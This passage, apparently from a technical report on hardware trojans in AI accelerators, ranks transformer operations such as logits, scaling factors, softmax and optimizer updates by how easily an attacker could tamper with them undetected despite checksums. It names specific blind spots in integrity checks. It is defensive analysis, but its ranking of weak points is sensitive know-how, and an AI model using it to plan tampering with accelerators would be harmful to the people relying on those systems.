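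There is even less evidence about transformers. Ahmed and colleagues cite *Stealthy Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators* (Dharavath and colleagues, 2026), which covers attacks on transformer accelerators as well as on image networks. They report that recent attacks of this kind severely reduced accuracy and added very little hardware. They do not say which operation was altered, so their summary does not show whether a checksum would cover it.

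### Ranking the gaps

The ranking below is an inference from the evidence on trojans, random faults and checks, and no experiment has tested it. It orders the operations by how well they would suit an attacker on a chip that already has plain matrix checksums. The criteria are:

- how directly a change influences the output
- how many values the attacker has to alter
- how much the attacker has to know about the model
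- which errors the best practical check would still miss
- how much it would cost to close the gap

The first three criteria count most, and the last two decide between operations that are otherwise close.

| Rank | Operation | Influence on the output | Values to alter | Knowledge of the model | What the best practical check misses | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logits and token choice | Direct | One or two | Which logit stands for which answer | Near-ties within the tolerance, and sampled tokens if the checker lacks the seed | Low for picking the largest logit, high for random sampling |
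| 2 | Scales and rounding | Strong, since one scale can affect a whole block or tensor | One or a few | Little to ruin accuracy, much to choose the answer | Errors that recur when the chip repeats the step | Low for extra copies of the scales, moderate for repeating the step |
| 3 | Activation functions | Indirect but flexible | About 4 to 89 in the digit network | Detailed | Any wrong value within the permitted range | High, because every element needs an independent calculation |
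| 4 | Softmax | Indirect, by shifting attention between tokens | One or two per row, possibly in many rows | Detailed | Swapped weights and wrong row sums within the limits | High, since duplication added 31% to 63% to attention's running time |
| 5 | Weight loading and data movement | Strong | 30 weights in the traffic-sign attack | Detailed | Little, if a trusted processor uses secret check weights | Moderate, because that processor needs the exact matrix results |
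| 6 | Optimizer updates | Delayed but lasting | One or more, often over many steps | Detailed, including how later training will respond | Small errors that always push in the same direction | High, because independent hardware has to repeat the steps |
| 7 | Normalization | Broad, since it rescales a token's whole vector | One | Little to cause damage, much to choose the answer | Errors within the tolerance | Low memory traffic inside the kernel, but about as much arithmetic as the operation |
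| 8 | Matrix products | Strong | Several, in a pattern that cancels | Detailed | Little, with secret weights and separate circuits | Low for large matrices |

Logits rank first because an attacker can choose the answer by changing one or two numbers, as FINN-Tro did without access to the trained model. They are also the best place to start adding protection. In a classifier that always picks the largest logit, a check just before the selection would remove most of the attacker's opportunity with very little overhead, and logits would then rank near the bottom. Random sampling is harder to protect because the checker also needs the seed and the sampling rules.

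Scales rank second, above activation functions, because one wrong scale changes many values in a coordinated way. The bit-flip attack by Abumandour and colleagues on small high-precision tensors suggests that an attacker could ruin accuracy without knowing the parameters. Forcing a particular wrong answer would be much harder, and for an attacker with that goal, activation functions are probably the better target.

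Activation functions and softmax have the most serious blind spots among the operations with published low-overhead checks. The results for tanh suggest that an attacker can work within the limits of a range check. Softmax ranks below activation functions partly because its product check is stricter. The effect of changing an attention weight is also harder to predict, because the weight depends on the user's text and the model averages over many tokens and attention heads.

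Weight loading ranks fifth because checksums of the original weights defend well against it, but its experimental support is stronger than that rank suggests. Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated their trojan on a commercial accelerator design, whereas none of the trojans in the previous table altered scales, softmax, normalization or an optimizer. On a chip that computes its checksums after loading, weight loading would rank second or third.

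The optimizer runs only during training. An error there can persist in the weights long after the trojan stops acting, and it would be copied with the model to other chips, which would make the optimizer an attractive target for a patient attacker. But later training can undo the change, and the attacker has to predict the effect of thousands of further updates.

The type of chip could change the order. In a design like FINN's, the last layer has its own circuit, so every number leaving that circuit is a logit. A GPU uses the same matrix circuits for every layer and every user's request, so a trojan there would first have to distinguish logits from other results. A GPU's special function units handle only a few functions, such as the exponentials in softmax and SiLU, so a trojan in one of them would already be close to unchecked values. Softmax and activation functions may therefore deserve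 to rank higher on GPUs than on custom chips.
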